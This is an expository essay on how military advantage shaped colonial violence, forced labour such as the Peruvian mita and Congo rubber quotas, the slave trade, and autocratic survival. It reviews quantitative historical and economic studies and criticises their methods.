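Comparing empires makes it hard to isolate the effect of weapons, because race, government and much else also varied. In New Zealand's Musket Wars, from about 1807 to the early 1840s, both sides were Māori and shared a language, a religion and customs of war. Any change in killing as guns spread is therefore better evidence of the effect of guns.

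A few muskets made little difference at first. In 1807 or 1808 the Ngāpuhi tribe of the far north took some into battle at Moremonui and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed them at close quarters. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika came back from England and Sydney with several hundred muskets. Over the next few years his armies attacked tribes to the south that had hardly any, and killed hundreds of people at a time. At Mātakitaki in 1822, many of the dead were crushed in the fort's ditches when people panicked at the gunfire. The killing declined in the 1830s, once most tribes had muskets.

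The number killed therefore rose as the gap opened and fell as it closed. The usual estimate is about 20,000 dead out of perhaps 100,000 people, but nobody counted either at the time, and the death toll may include people who died of hunger or disease after fleeing. Potatoes, a new crop, also affected the timing by letting war parties travel much farther, and so did Christianity, which spread among the Māori in the 1830s, just as the fighting declined. The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars continued older quarrels and that their name exaggerates the importance of the musket. The quarrels were older, but fighting over them had not killed people on this scale before.

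The Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, were home to some 1,700 Moriori, whose law forbade killing. In November and December 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived by ship with muskets, clubs and hatchets. The Moriori met in council, decided to keep to their law and planned to offer the newcomers a share of the islands. Before the Moriori could make the offer, the invaders attacked, killing about 300 people and enslaving the rest. By the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori were alive. Most of the others had died in slavery, from disease, overwork and despair.

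This is the clearest case for the impunity view, because the victims posed no threat and offered no resistance. It also shows that surrender does not always save lives. The invaders had left their homeland under pressure from better-armed enemies, but that experience of weakness did not restrain them. Muskets made the conquest possible, and the invaders' reason for it was a tradition of claiming land by conquest. One of them later told a court that they had taken possession of the land and its people according to their customs.

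### Australia and California

In Australia and California, settlers had better weapons than the Indigenous people and wanted their land. The estimates below compare deaths on each side. All are uncertain, especially those for Queensland.

| Frontier | Indigenous people killed | Settlers and their allies killed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania, 1824–31 | 600–900 | More than 200 | 3–4 to 1 |
| Queensland, 1820s to early 1900s | 10,000–65,000 | About 1,500 | 7–43 to 1 |
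| California, 1846–73 | 9,500–16,000 | Fewer than 1,400 | At least 7 to 1 |

Tasmanian settlers had slow, unreliable muskets, and an Aboriginal fighter could throw several spears while a settler reloaded. The ratio was higher in Queensland, where the killing continued into the age of breech-loading rifles. This fits the idea that a wider gap leads to more killing, but Queensland's government also ran the Native Police, a mounted force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers. The troopers could track people through country that settlers did not know.

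The range for Queensland reflects a dispute over method. In the early 1980s the historian Henry Reynolds estimated roughly 10,000 deaths. In 2014 Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen estimated about 65,000, largely by multiplying the estimated number of Native Police patrols by the average number of deaths in the patrols whose records survive. Their figure is too high if the surviving records describe unusually violent patrols, and too low if officers left killings out of their reports.

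A research project at the University of Newcastle in Australia, led by the historian Lyndall Ryan, lists more than 400 massacres of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people between 1788 and 1930, with over 10,000 dead. It defines a massacre as the killing of at least six undefended people in one operation, because losing six could cripple a typical camp of about twenty. These figures are minimums, since the project excludes smaller killings and those for which it found no evidence. MacDonald's list has only two wars in Australia, so a statistical study of colonial wars misses most of this violence.

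Attackers did not always need advanced weapons to kill civilians. At Myall Creek in New South Wales in 1838, a group of stockmen tied up at least 28 Aboriginal people, mostly women, children and old men, and killed most of them with swords. The colony hanged seven of the killers. The government could punish such crimes when it chose to, but it seldom did so again, and settlers became more careful to hide the evidence.

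The killing in California is harder to explain by weapons. Native Californians had faced people with guns since the Spanish arrived in 1769, yet the organised killing was worst after the United States took over in 1846. The gap in weapons had not suddenly widened, but the population and the government had changed. The gold rush raised the number of newcomers from about 14,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852. The new state paid for militia expeditions against Native people, and Congress refunded much of the cost. State law also kept Native people from testifying against whites and, from 1854, prohibited selling them guns.

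The historian Benjamin Madley, who compiled the Californian figures, estimates that the Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873. Direct killing caused the deaths of roughly 6 to 11 percent of the original population. Disease, hunger and forced labour caused most of the rest of the decline. California supports MacDonald's finding about settlers because, with a similar gap in weapons, the killing increased greatly once many people wanted the land and a government paid them to clear it.

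### The twentieth century and wars between equals

The recorded rate of civilian victimisation in colonial wars rose from 69 percent in the nineteenth century to 87 percent in the twentieth, and the rate of mass killing rose from 8 to 21 percent, while colonial powers won less often. If impunity were the main cause, colonial armies should have attacked civilians less as their opponents became harder to beat. Better records explain some of the rise, because journalists, survivors and official inquiries left far more evidence about Algeria in the 1950s than about a punitive expedition of the 1850s.

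The kind of war also changed after 1917. Wars of conquest made up 60 percent of the cases on MacDonald's list before then and 13 percent afterwards. Most of the later cases were rebellions, and 84 percent involved guerrilla tactics. Once he accounts for such differences, wars after 1917 were no more likely than earlier ones to involve civilian victimisation. Across the whole list, colonial powers targeted civilians less often in wars of conquest than in rebellions, the reverse of what Downes found for interstate wars. MacDonald suggests that this is a selection effect, because governments could choose to conquer places where they expected an easy victory but could not choose where a rebellion would break out. This agrees with Downes's other claim, that armies turn on civilians when they are struggling.

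The Second World War is the strongest counter-example to the impunity view. Germany and the Soviet Union were close enough in strength to fight for almost four years, and about 27 million Soviet citizens died, well over half of them civilians. That was roughly one in seven of the population, not far below the usual estimate for the Musket Wars. Desperation can explain some of what the armies did, but not the murder of about six million Jews, which began when Germany was winning. The German government also planned to empty much of eastern Europe of its inhabitants and settle it with Germans. These aims resembled those of settlers on a colonial frontier, though Germany's main enemy had tanks and aircraft as good as its own.

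Even in this war, most of the civilians who were killed died where one side had complete control. The Jews of occupied Poland and Ukraine had almost no weapons, and the strength of the Red Army hundreds of miles away did not protect them. The relevant gap was between the killers and their victims, not between the two armies. But armed men have this advantage over unarmed civilians in nearly every war, so it cannot explain why only some armies commit massacres.

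Chae (2025), in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, uses data on 60 governments and 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. He measures a government's military capacity by its number of soldiers, its military spending and its spending per soldier, and checks whether its forces deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a given year. On average, capacity made no difference, but it had opposite effects under different conditions. An increase of one standard deviation in capacity raised the chance of such killings by 28 percentage points in a full dictatorship and lowered it by 9 points in a full democracy. It raised the chance by 16 points where the rebels came from an ethnic group shut out of political power, and lowered it by 6 points where they did not.

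Chae argues that a capable army carries out its government's wishes more effectively, whatever they are. Its soldiers are better supplied and controlled, so they have less reason to loot and can tell rebels from bystanders more easily. But if the government gains from killing civilians and faces no political consequences for it, the same army kills more of them. Most colonised peoples were vulnerable to this because they had no vote in the countries that ruled them. The study covers civil wars in recent decades and does not measure the rebels' weapons, so applying it to colonial wars is a guess. Still, Chae's argument would explain why Morrow and MacDonald found that power alone had so little effect.

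## Whether military superiority led to forced labour, slavery and tribute

How an army treats civilians, and what it takes from them, depends heavily on what its government wants from them. By 1800 the British had a far greater military advantage over Aboriginal Australians than over the people of Bengal. They taxed Bengal heavily, but in Australia they mainly wanted land. Other places, including much of the Sahara, offered so little that conquerors governed them lightly or hardly at all.

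A wide gap makes people cheap to subdue. Whether exploiting them pays also depends on how much they produce and on the cost of making them hand it over. A ruler's yearly gain from *n* people is roughly

n(v − s) − F

where v is the value of the labour or goods he can take from each person, s the cost of supervising that person and F the cost of the forces that prevent a rebellion. Better weapons lower F and perhaps s, but do little to v. Suppose 10,000 farmers yield 5 each and cost 2 each to supervise. The ruler loses money if his garrison costs 40,000 and gains 20,000 if it costs 10,000. If 10,000 herders scattered over a desert also yield 5 each but cost 6 to supervise, he loses money even with a free garrison.

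### The gun-slave cycle

Europeans obtained millions of slaves from West Africa without conquering the places the slaves came from, mostly by buying them from African rulers and merchants. The military gap that led to their capture was therefore usually between one African people and its neighbours. Captors sold prisoners for firearms and used the firearms to take more prisoners, a pattern historians call the gun-slave cycle.

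The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described selling captives for guns as a choice between raiding and being raided. Suppose two kingdoms each get 10 a year if they leave each other alone. If only one raids the other and sells the captives for guns, it gets 12 and its neighbour gets 2. If both do so, each gets 5. Each kingdom gets more by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and end up with 5 instead of 10.

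The Asante's rise shows how much access to guns could matter. In the late seventeenth century the state of Denkyira, in what is now Ghana, sold war captives and gold for guns and powder. The Asante got guns themselves, cut off Denkyira's supply, and won their independence from Denkyira in 1701. They then expanded, and kept guns from the peoples they controlled to the north.

Radburn (2021) notes in *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807* that historians disagree about how typical it was for Africans to acquire guns to capture slaves. Philip Curtin argued that many African wars had political causes and that captives were a by-product. John Thornton thinks rulers bought more guns because they were building larger armies, not the other way round. David Northrup points out that people in what is now south-eastern Nigeria used guns for hunting, self-defence and funerals.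 The Asante king Osei Bonsu said he would never make war to catch slaves "like a thief", though he was speaking to a British envoy after Britain had banned the trade.

If Curtin and Thornton are right, the numbers of guns and captives could rise together even if guns caused no enslavement. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tries to use timing to tell whether they did. Powder is exchanged for a captive at once, but capturing people and marching them to the coast takes time. If guns helped captors, an unusually large shipment of powder should lead to more slave exports the following year.

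Whatley used yearly British figures from 1699 to 1807. He measured gunpowder because customs officials did not list guns separately, and because guns last for years while powder spoils in the tropics. His main equation is, in simplified form,

ΔSₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + earlier changes + u

where ΔSₜ is the change in the logarithm of slave exports in year *t*, and eₜ₋₁ is how far the previous year's gunpowder was above its usual level for that number of slaves. The earlier changes are those in slaves, gunpowder and trade goods over the four preceding years, and u is an error term. The full version also allows for slave prices.

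Some captives taken with British powder ended up on French or Portuguese ships. Whatley therefore gives British gunpowder more weight in years when Britain dominated its main slaving ports. With this adjustment, α is 0.15, so gunpowder 10 percent above its usual level raised slave exports by about 1.4 percent the next year. A result this strong would occur by chance 5.3 percent of the time. Without the adjustment, α is 0.12 and not statistically significant.

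The reverse effect is larger. When slave exports grew by 10 percent, gunpowder shipments grew about 8 percent faster the next year and 7 percent faster the year after. Whatley combines the two effects and writes that 1 percent more gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 percent over five years. But his graph shows an increase of about half of 1 percent, and this smaller figure is far more plausible and agrees with his other estimates.

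Whatley also looks for changes in the gunpowder supply that had nothing to do with Africa. When a European war ended, the British government bought less powder and the mills had spare capacity, so exporters could get it cheaply. Using only these changes, he finds that 10 percent more gunpowder raised slave exports by a little under 2 percent the next year. But peace also made it safer for slave ships to sail, which could have raised slave exports too. He controls for the total value of goods shipped, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

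His comparison with other goods supports his theory less than he suggests. He replaced gunpowder with 17 other imports to see whether they also predicted slave exports. Wrought iron did, which fits his theory because the category may have included guns. But glass and miscellaneous manufactures did too, and their results were statistically stronger than gunpowder's. Glass was no help in capturing people, so some of the gunpowder effect may reflect trade in general. His study makes it likely that guns increased the supply of captives, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

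Guns led to a large trade in people only where there were also buyers for captives. In West Africa, the demand for labour on American plantations made captives the obvious thing to sell. Māori tribes also raced to buy muskets, but the traders who sold them mostly wanted flax and food. The tribes put captives to work preparing flax, but no trade in people on the West African scale developed.

### Tribute or settlement

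*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) gives the best-known explanation of why Europeans exploited some colonies and settled others. Europeans could force people in densely populated areas to work in mines and on plantations, or take over the taxes and tribute that earlier rulers had collected. Sparsely populated areas had less labour to exploit and more room for settlers, who set up laws that protected property and encouraged investment.

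Acemoglu and his co-authors use the term "extractive institutions" for arrangements that concentrate power in a small elite and leave most people at risk of losing what they own. They argue that such institutions discouraged investment, which mattered most once industrialisation began, and that this is why former colonies that were relatively rich in 1500 tend to be relatively poor now. Nobody has income figures for 1500, so they use the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 and the number of people per square kilometre instead.

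The table below divides former colonies at the midpoint of each measure. The incomes are approximate, converted from average logarithms, and adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Former colonies, by conditions in 1500 | Countries | European share of population in 1900 | Typical income per person in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less urban (average 2.4% in towns) | 21 | 30.5% | $6,600 |
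| More urban (average 10.5% in towns) | 20 | 6.0% | $3,300 |
| Sparsely populated (average 0.8 per km²) | 47 | 18.7% | $4,000 |
| Densely populated (average 9.1 per km²) | 44 | 4.7% | $1,800 |

The European shares support the claim about settlement, but the incomes support the claim about extraction only indirectly, because they do not measure how much forced labour or tribute each colony suffered. The reversal also concerns places rather than peoples. Acemoglu and colleagues say that much of the native population of North America and New Zealand did not survive colonisation to share in the later wealth.

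Their theory implies that conquerors often had a smaller military advantage over the societies that had more worth taking. Densely populated societies tended to have states, armies and better weapons, so they were harder to defeat. But once defeated, they were worth more to the conqueror and already had officials who knew how to collect taxes.

Critics dispute both measures of wealth. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) reports a slightly positive but statistically insignificant relationship between modern income and a different measure of urbanisation that covers more countries. It also argues that the density figures do not properly measure people per unit of arable land. A country with 4 million people on a million square kilometres has 4 people per square kilometre, but if 96 percent of it is desert, its farmland has 100 per square kilometre. Acemoglu and colleagues also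 lacked the data to include sub-Saharan Africa in their urbanisation tests, though they included it in their population density tests.

Even if the reversal is real, institutions may not explain it. Capital as Power's *The 'Reversal of Fortune'* (2021) attributes it to spare land. When the prices of farm exports rose, Australia could bring new land into production and Egypt could not. On this view, sparsely populated colonies grew rich because they had spare land, regardless of their laws.

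The economists William Easterly and Ross Levine put more weight on what settlers brought, such as education, technology and links to foreign markets. They found that former colonies where Europeans made up a larger share of the population during the colonial period tend to have higher incomes today. This holds even among colonies where Europeans were less than 12.5 percent of the population. They estimate that once the European share exceeded 4.8 percent, the benefits to later income outweighed any harm from extractive institutions.

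They agree that Europeans settled less where many indigenous people lived, so they disagree more about the consequences of settlement than about its causes. Easterly and Levine's estimate also does not show whether colonised people gained. They warn that income today does not measure the effect of colonisation on people's welfare, and average income can rise because settlers have replaced the earlier inhabitants.

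### Forced mining in Peru

Comparing whole countries leaves too many differences to account for, so some economists compare neighbouring villages instead. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) studies a labour draft that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica.

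Epidemics had made workers scarce and wages high, and the Crown wanted to restore silver production to the level of the 1550s. In 1571 Viceroy Francisco Toledo ordered a survey to find out how many workers this would take. The labour draft assigned about 14,000 men to Potosí and 3,300 to Huancavelica. Some travelled up to 1,000 kilometres each way.

Spain had won Peru with steel, horses and some guns, but it needed few soldiers to run the mita, a forced labour draft for the mines. Local native leaders chose the conscripts, took them to the mines and made sure they reported for work. A leader who sent too few had to pay enough silver to hire replacements, which kept Spain's supervision costs low. The system still relied on the threat of Spanish force, but Spain did not have to fight every year to maintain it.

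The draft applied on one side of a boundary and not on the other. Dell's equation is

y = a + γM + f(location) + controls + u

where y is an outcome such as household consumption, M is 1 in districts subject to the mita and 0 elsewhere, and f(location) allows living standards to change gradually across the map. The number γ measures any sudden jump at the boundary. The method, called regression discontinuity, works only if nothing else changes suddenly there. Dell therefore uses a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where altitude and language were similar on both sides. Records from 1572 show that Spanish officials had set similar tribute rates on both sides too.

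Household consumption in 2001 was around 25 percent lower on the mita side. Children there were about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth, in a region where 40 percent of children were stunted. The consumption result is not statistically significant when Dell uses the most flexible controls for location, because the household survey covered only about a quarter of the districts. The stunting result is firmer, drawing on data from more than 100,000 children.

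People on both sides of the boundary were exploited. Outside the mita area, large landowners built up estates called haciendas, with peasants attached to them. Inside it, Spain discouraged haciendas because they competed with the mita for workers. Dell suggests that the landowners later used their political connections to get roads, which still benefit their poorer neighbours. The 25 percent gap is therefore between two kinds of colonial exploitation, and the total effect of Spanish rule could be quite different. Migration may also explain part of the gap, since many men fled the mita and may have differed from those who stayed.

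### Forced rubber collection in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in large areas of the north. He was a majority shareholder in both. Demand for rubber had jumped after the invention of the pneumatic tire.

*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies forced people to work. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took ten of every fourteen days. One or two European agents ran each post, with 25 to 80 African guards carrying rifles. Another 65 to 100 guards lived in the surrounding villages and carried muzzle-loading guns that European armies had long since discarded. If villagers resisted, the companies could call in the state's army.

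The guards usually came from other regions, so they had few ties to the people they controlled. They took families hostage, whipped men who fell short and killed others. They had to present a severed human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted ammunition. They also jailed or killed chiefs who would not cooperate. The company imprisoned 44 chiefs around one post in a single month. Old guns were enough against scattered villages without an army, and having many guards mattered more to the companies than having the best weapons.

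The Spanish could take over a long-established government in Peru, but northern Congo had little central government. Historians report that more centralised peoples farther south resisted the companies better.

The companies' borders followed river basins because Europeans knew little about the interior when they drew them. Lowes and Montero use surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people living within 100 kilometres of the borders. Those just inside have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than those just outside, against an average of about five, and roughly a quarter less wealth, measured by household possessions. Women and children inside are also shorter for their age.

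River basins might differ from their surroundings for natural reasons, so the two economists repeated the comparison for the country's other major basins. Most showed smaller effects. The companies left in 1906, but the difference has lasted a century, possibly because the companies replaced chiefs with men who answered to them. In a survey of 520 people in a border town, those with roots inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to report that their ancestral village elected its chief. They were also more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on one another.

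All these studies measure the effects of extraction better than its causes. In Peru and the Congo, people on both sides of the boundary faced the same colonial power with much the same weapons. This makes the effect of forced labour easier to isolate, but the comparison cannot show whether a wider gap in weapons would have led to more forced labour. Whatley comes closest to testing a cause, but his evidence concerns gunpowder sold to Africans, not European superiority over them. No single dataset records how much labour or tribute conquerors took from each people, how large the gap in weapons was and what supervision cost.

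### Wanting labour and wanting land

A conqueror who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive. One who wants only their land lacks that reason, as would a ruler whose machines could do all the work. But a conqueror can need labour without needing particular people to survive.

Suppose a worker who gets enough food and rest produces a surplus of 10 a year for 20 years, or 200 in total. If his master starves and overworks him, he produces 25 a year but dies after four years, for a total of 100. A master who expects to stay for 20 years and cannot replace the worker gains more by keeping him alive. A master who expects to leave after four years gets 40 by treating him well and 100 by working him to death. A master who stays for 20 years but can buy a new captive for 20 also gains more by working people to death. He can go through five people in that time, the first of whom costs him nothing,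 and gain 500 minus 80, or 420, instead of 200.

The Spanish Crown was closest to the first master. It expected to need Peruvian labour for generations, and officials remembered that earlier mining ventures in the Caribbean had wiped out much of the workforce. They kept an existing rule that no more than a seventh of a community's men could be away at once. They also protected native farmland, partly to prevent a population collapse. These protections also kept Spain's costs down, because the mines paid less than a man needed to live on and his village had to make up the rest. Even so, the demographer Noble David Cook estimates that Peru's native population fell by about half between 1570 and 1620, mostly from disease.

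The Congo is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that people are protected when others need their labour. The companies could not collect rubber without villagers, and their contracts ran for 30 and 50 years, yet huge numbers of people died. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate of 10 million deaths across the whole Congo between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. That figure is not based on a reliable census, includes deaths from disease and famine as well as killings, and covers an area well beyond the two concessions. But the rubber quotas clearly contributed to the deaths, because they kept men from tending their fields, and hungry people fell ill more easily.

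The agents' pay explains much of this. It depended on how much rubber they delivered, so they gained from each year's harvest and lost little if the village was empty ten years later. The vines were also running out, and were nearly exhausted by 1905, so even a company with a 50-year contract had little reason to preserve its workforce.

Caribbean sugar planters also needed workers, but for a long time they could replace those who died by buying captives from Africa. When Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, planters had more reason to keep enslaved people alive and encourage births, but Jamaica's enslaved population kept falling until emancipation in the 1830s. The Māori who conquered the Chatham Islands enslaved the Moriori they did not kill, and most of the enslaved Moriori died too.

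Settlers who wanted land had even less reason for restraint. In California, newcomers forced some Native people to work, but the gold rush had brought so many other workers that few employers depended on Native labour. The Spanish Crown, by contrast, protected native villages in the mita area because it had nobody else to send to the mines.

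## Modern weapons and the power of rulers over their subjects

Conquerors had more reason to keep workers alive when they could not replace them. Rulers have often depended similarly on their own subjects, as taxpayers and soldiers. According to an old argument, weapons determine how strong this dependence is. Ordinary people can demand something in return for fighting when the best weapons are cheap and armies need many people to use them, but they lose that bargaining power when the best weapons are expensive and need few people.

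Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy, and galleys, whose rowers were mostly poor citizens, to radical democracy. Max Weber thought armies of knights made feudalism inevitable. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, quotes George Orwell's similar argument that costly weapons favour despots, while cheap, simple ones give common people a chance.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed the idea into a theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His "military participation ratio" is the share of a population that a state uses for war. He expected rulers to reduce inequality between social ranks as this ratio rose, because they needed the cooperation of more people. Cheap rifles raised the ratio by making mass conscription worthwhile, and tanks and aircraft later lowered it.

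Weapons also affect how many people a ruler needs to put down a revolt. Suppose 100,000 people march on his palace. If a soldier with a musket can hold back 10 of them, the ruler needs 10,000 loyal soldiers. If a soldier with an automatic rifle can hold back 100, the ruler needs only 1,000, so he can choose them carefully and pay them well.

### The rise and decline of the mass army

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested what made armies large, using figures they collected on the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives averages for the years when these states were at war.

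| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Until the twentieth century armies grew mainly because populations did. Many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, when the government declared that every citizen had a duty to defend the nation. Onorato and his co-authors think railways mattered more. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. They compared the two explanations with the equation

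M(i,t) = aᵢ + b₁R(t) + b₂W(t) + b₃C(t) + u

where M is the size of country *i*'s armed forces in year *t*, aᵢ a constant for each country and u an error term. R is 1 from 1789 onward, W is 1 from 1859, when armies first made major use of railways in war, and C is 1 from 1970, around the time cruise missiles became effective. Each is 0 before its date, so each b measures a lasting jump or fall.

They found no clear change after 1789. After 1859, wartime forces were about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population serving rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, the share fell by 2 points, almost to its earlier level. When they controlled for the length of each country's railways, the jump at 1859 mostly disappeared, and each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

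Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war usually took control of their railways without building more track. This makes it less likely that states built railways because they wanted large armies. The evidence that cruise missiles caused the later decline in army size is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the missiles arrived alongside nuclear weapons, satellites and higher wages, any of which could have made governments want fewer soldiers. However, Hariri and Wingender find that, for the same military spending, states with more advanced arms have fewer soldiers, which supports Andreski's claim that modern weapons replace people.

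It is harder to show that mass armies gave people political rights. Onorato and his co-authors find that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other states did. They take this as evidence that political rights make people more willing to serve, but the correlation also fits Andreski's theory that mass mobilisation leads to political rights.

The dates of conscription do not fit his theory neatly either. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813 but kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Britain gave most men the vote in 1884, more than thirty years before it conscripted anyone for a mass army. The First World War fits better, because several countries widened the vote during or just after it. Soldiers can bargain only if their ruler cannot force them to serve, and a government with a strong police force often can. Mass armies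 may also lead to more equal treatment without democracy. In the 1940s the Chinese Communists took land from landlords and gave it to peasants, whom they needed as soldiers, but they did not introduce free elections.

### Why poor autocracies have modern weapons

Even if rulers no longer need mass armies, subjects can still win rights by revolting. Uprisings contributed to two-thirds of successful democratisations between 1820 and 2010, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tested whether better weapons have made such revolts less likely to succeed. They combined records of when governments adopted 29 weapon types with data on which autocracies became democracies.

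Weapons spread much faster than wealth. In 2010 the poorest countries had lower incomes per person than the richest countries had in 1820. But Hariri and Wingender explain in *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* that these poor countries had, on average, adopted as many types of weapon as the rich countries had by the 1960s. Weapons also became cheaper for what they could do. A modern assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century.

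In western Europe, weapons and industry developed together. Krupp made steel as well as guns, and Henry Bessemer invented his steelmaking process to build better artillery. European rulers therefore got better weapons at about the time a growing middle class began to demand political rights. Elsewhere, rulers could buy the weapons long before their countries had industrialised. Hariri and Wingender call this a "coercive imbalance". *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, their follow-up study in The Journal of Politics, covers the years since 1850 and finds that the imbalance led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. They argue that a ruler with modern weapons has less need to build an efficient tax system or to offer representation in return for taxes.

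### How they tried to show causation

A simple comparison could mislead, because a dictator who is already secure may find it easier to buy weapons, and one who fears a revolt may buy more of them. Hariri and Wingender therefore looked for something that affected a ruler's weapons but that he did not control. They used the weapons of other countries, giving nearby countries more weight. In simplified form,

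Z(i,t) = Σₖ I(k,t)/D(i,k)

where I(k,t) is the arms technology index of another country *k* in year *t*, and D(i,k) is its distance from country *i*. A new weapon in a country 500 kilometres away raises Z ten times as much as the same weapon 5,000 kilometres away.

They first used this measure to predict how well armed each autocracy would be, then tested whether the predicted level of arms made democratisation less likely. Economists call a measure like Z an instrument. It works only if nearby countries' weapons affect a country's chance of becoming democratic only by changing how well armed that country is. That would be false if, for example, the nearby countries also sent troops to protect its dictator.

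They estimate that the best-armed autocracies are 1.3 percentage points less likely to democratise in a given year than the worst-armed ones. If the yearly chance were 1 percent for the best-armed and 2.3 percent for the worst-armed, about 10 percent of the first group and 21 percent of the second would become democracies over ten years, a difference of 11 points. The profile of their research gives a ten-year difference of 14 points, but that seems to come from compounding 1.3 percent like interest. A steady yearly difference of 1.3 points cannot produce a ten-year difference of more than 13.

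### What happens after people resist

In 2025 Hariri and Wingender updated part of this analysis. They used NAVCO, a database of resistance movements since 1900, and followed autocracies from five years before a movement began to five years after. They split the autocracies into two equal groups, those with more weapon types than their income, the year and their own usual level would predict, and those with fewer.

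In the less well-armed countries, democratisation was about 15 percentage points more likely one year after resistance began than one year before, and it stayed more likely than usual for the next four years. In the better-armed countries, there was no clear effect after one year and essentially none later. One sentence in the paper attributes the weak effect to the less well-armed countries, but the graph and the rest of the discussion show that this is an error. The caption to a related graph on the University of Copenhagen's page also reverses the groups.

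The graph has the same selection effect as a list of wars. It includes only movements that began, so it leaves out people who were too afraid of a well-armed government to protest.

Since 1816, democratisation has been about twice as common in the less well-armed half of autocracies as in the better-armed half. Most of that difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989. Hariri and Wingender suggest that this relationship may have been different during the Cold War, which would make sense if American or Soviet support mattered more to a dictator's survival than his own arsenal.

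### An independent check

In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (2023), Sen, Maitra and Cameron reran the original study with its data and code and got the same main results. They then changed the index so that older weapons counted for less. In the index for 2000, a weapon adopted in 1999 counted fully and one adopted in 1900 counted a hundredth as much. The estimates stayed similar, though some became less statistically certain and the instrument predicted weapons somewhat less well. Leaving out any one country, decade or region also made little difference.

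They were less sure about the instrument. Hariri and Wingender had reported that it was unrelated to income, trade, wars and smaller military disputes, which would make it more believable that the instrument affected democracy only through weapons. Sen and colleagues tested the reported result by shuffling the instrument's values at random 1,000 times and counting how often the shuffled values were related to each of the four at least as strongly as the real values were. This never happened for trade or military disputes, but it happened once for income and 21 times for wars. By this test, the instrument is related to all four, so the weapons of nearby countries might also affect democracy through trade or war.

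Two things that both rise over time can look related when neither affects the other, and the test does not rule this out. Real weapons data rise gradually, as income and trade do, but shuffling destroys that pattern. Sen and her co-authors would have preferred to reshuffle the data before building the instrument, but this would have taken their computers about ten days. They confirmed that the result is stable, but left open whether the weapons themselves caused it.

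### Why coups are the exception

Hariri and Wingender also found that advanced arms made every form of regime change less likely except military coups. They suggest that two effects may cancel out, because better weapons make it easier for an army to seize power but also please officers and make them less inclined to try. The political scientist Samuel Huntington similarly advised new democracies to give their generals "toys".

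A simpler explanation is that weapons protect a ruler only from people who do not control those weapons. In the palace example, a ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers with muskets and loses 500 still has 95 percent of the force he needs, while a ruler who needs 1,000 soldiers with automatic rifles and loses 500 has only half. The second ruler depends on fewer people, but each of them matters more. Even a ruler with tanks and helicopters needs crews who will obey him, unless AI could replace the crews.

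Egypt and Syria show how much a ruler depends on the army's loyalty. In 2011 Egypt's army had thousands of tanks, but it did not fire on the crowds in Cairo, and its generals removed President Hosni Mubarak. Many officers in Syria's army came from the same religious minority as President Bashar al-Assad, and most of them stayed loyal. The army used tanks and helicopters against the opposition, and Assad stayed in power for more than thirteen years after the uprising began. When rebels attacked in late 2024, his army collapsed within two weeks, although it still had far heavier weapons than they did.

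Rulers can guard against coups by promoting relatives, creating rival forces and keeping officers from working together. But these measures can weaken the army in a foreign war, and Stephen Biddle gives them as one reason some governments never master modern tactics.

### Other reasons autocrats survive

A foreign protector can keep a ruler in power whether or not the ruler has good weapons. In 1953 Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in East Germany. In 1989 the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers there, with much better weapons than in 1953, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks and the government fell. Foreign support also makes the effect of weapons hard to isolate, because a patron often supplies both weapons and protection. *Who Gets the Guns?* (2025) notes that the United States gives substantial aid to the militaries of autocracies that abuse human rights. Hariri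 and Wingender's instrument does not fully solve this problem, since a country close to a well-armed power may get both weapons and protection from it.

Oil money can also pay for weapons, loyal police and low taxes, so researchers could mistake the effect of oil for the effect of weapons. Sen and her co-authors found no statistically clear difference between members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and other countries. This makes it less likely that oil explains the whole result. But OPEC has never had many more than a dozen members at once, and it doesn't include some major exporters, such as Russia.

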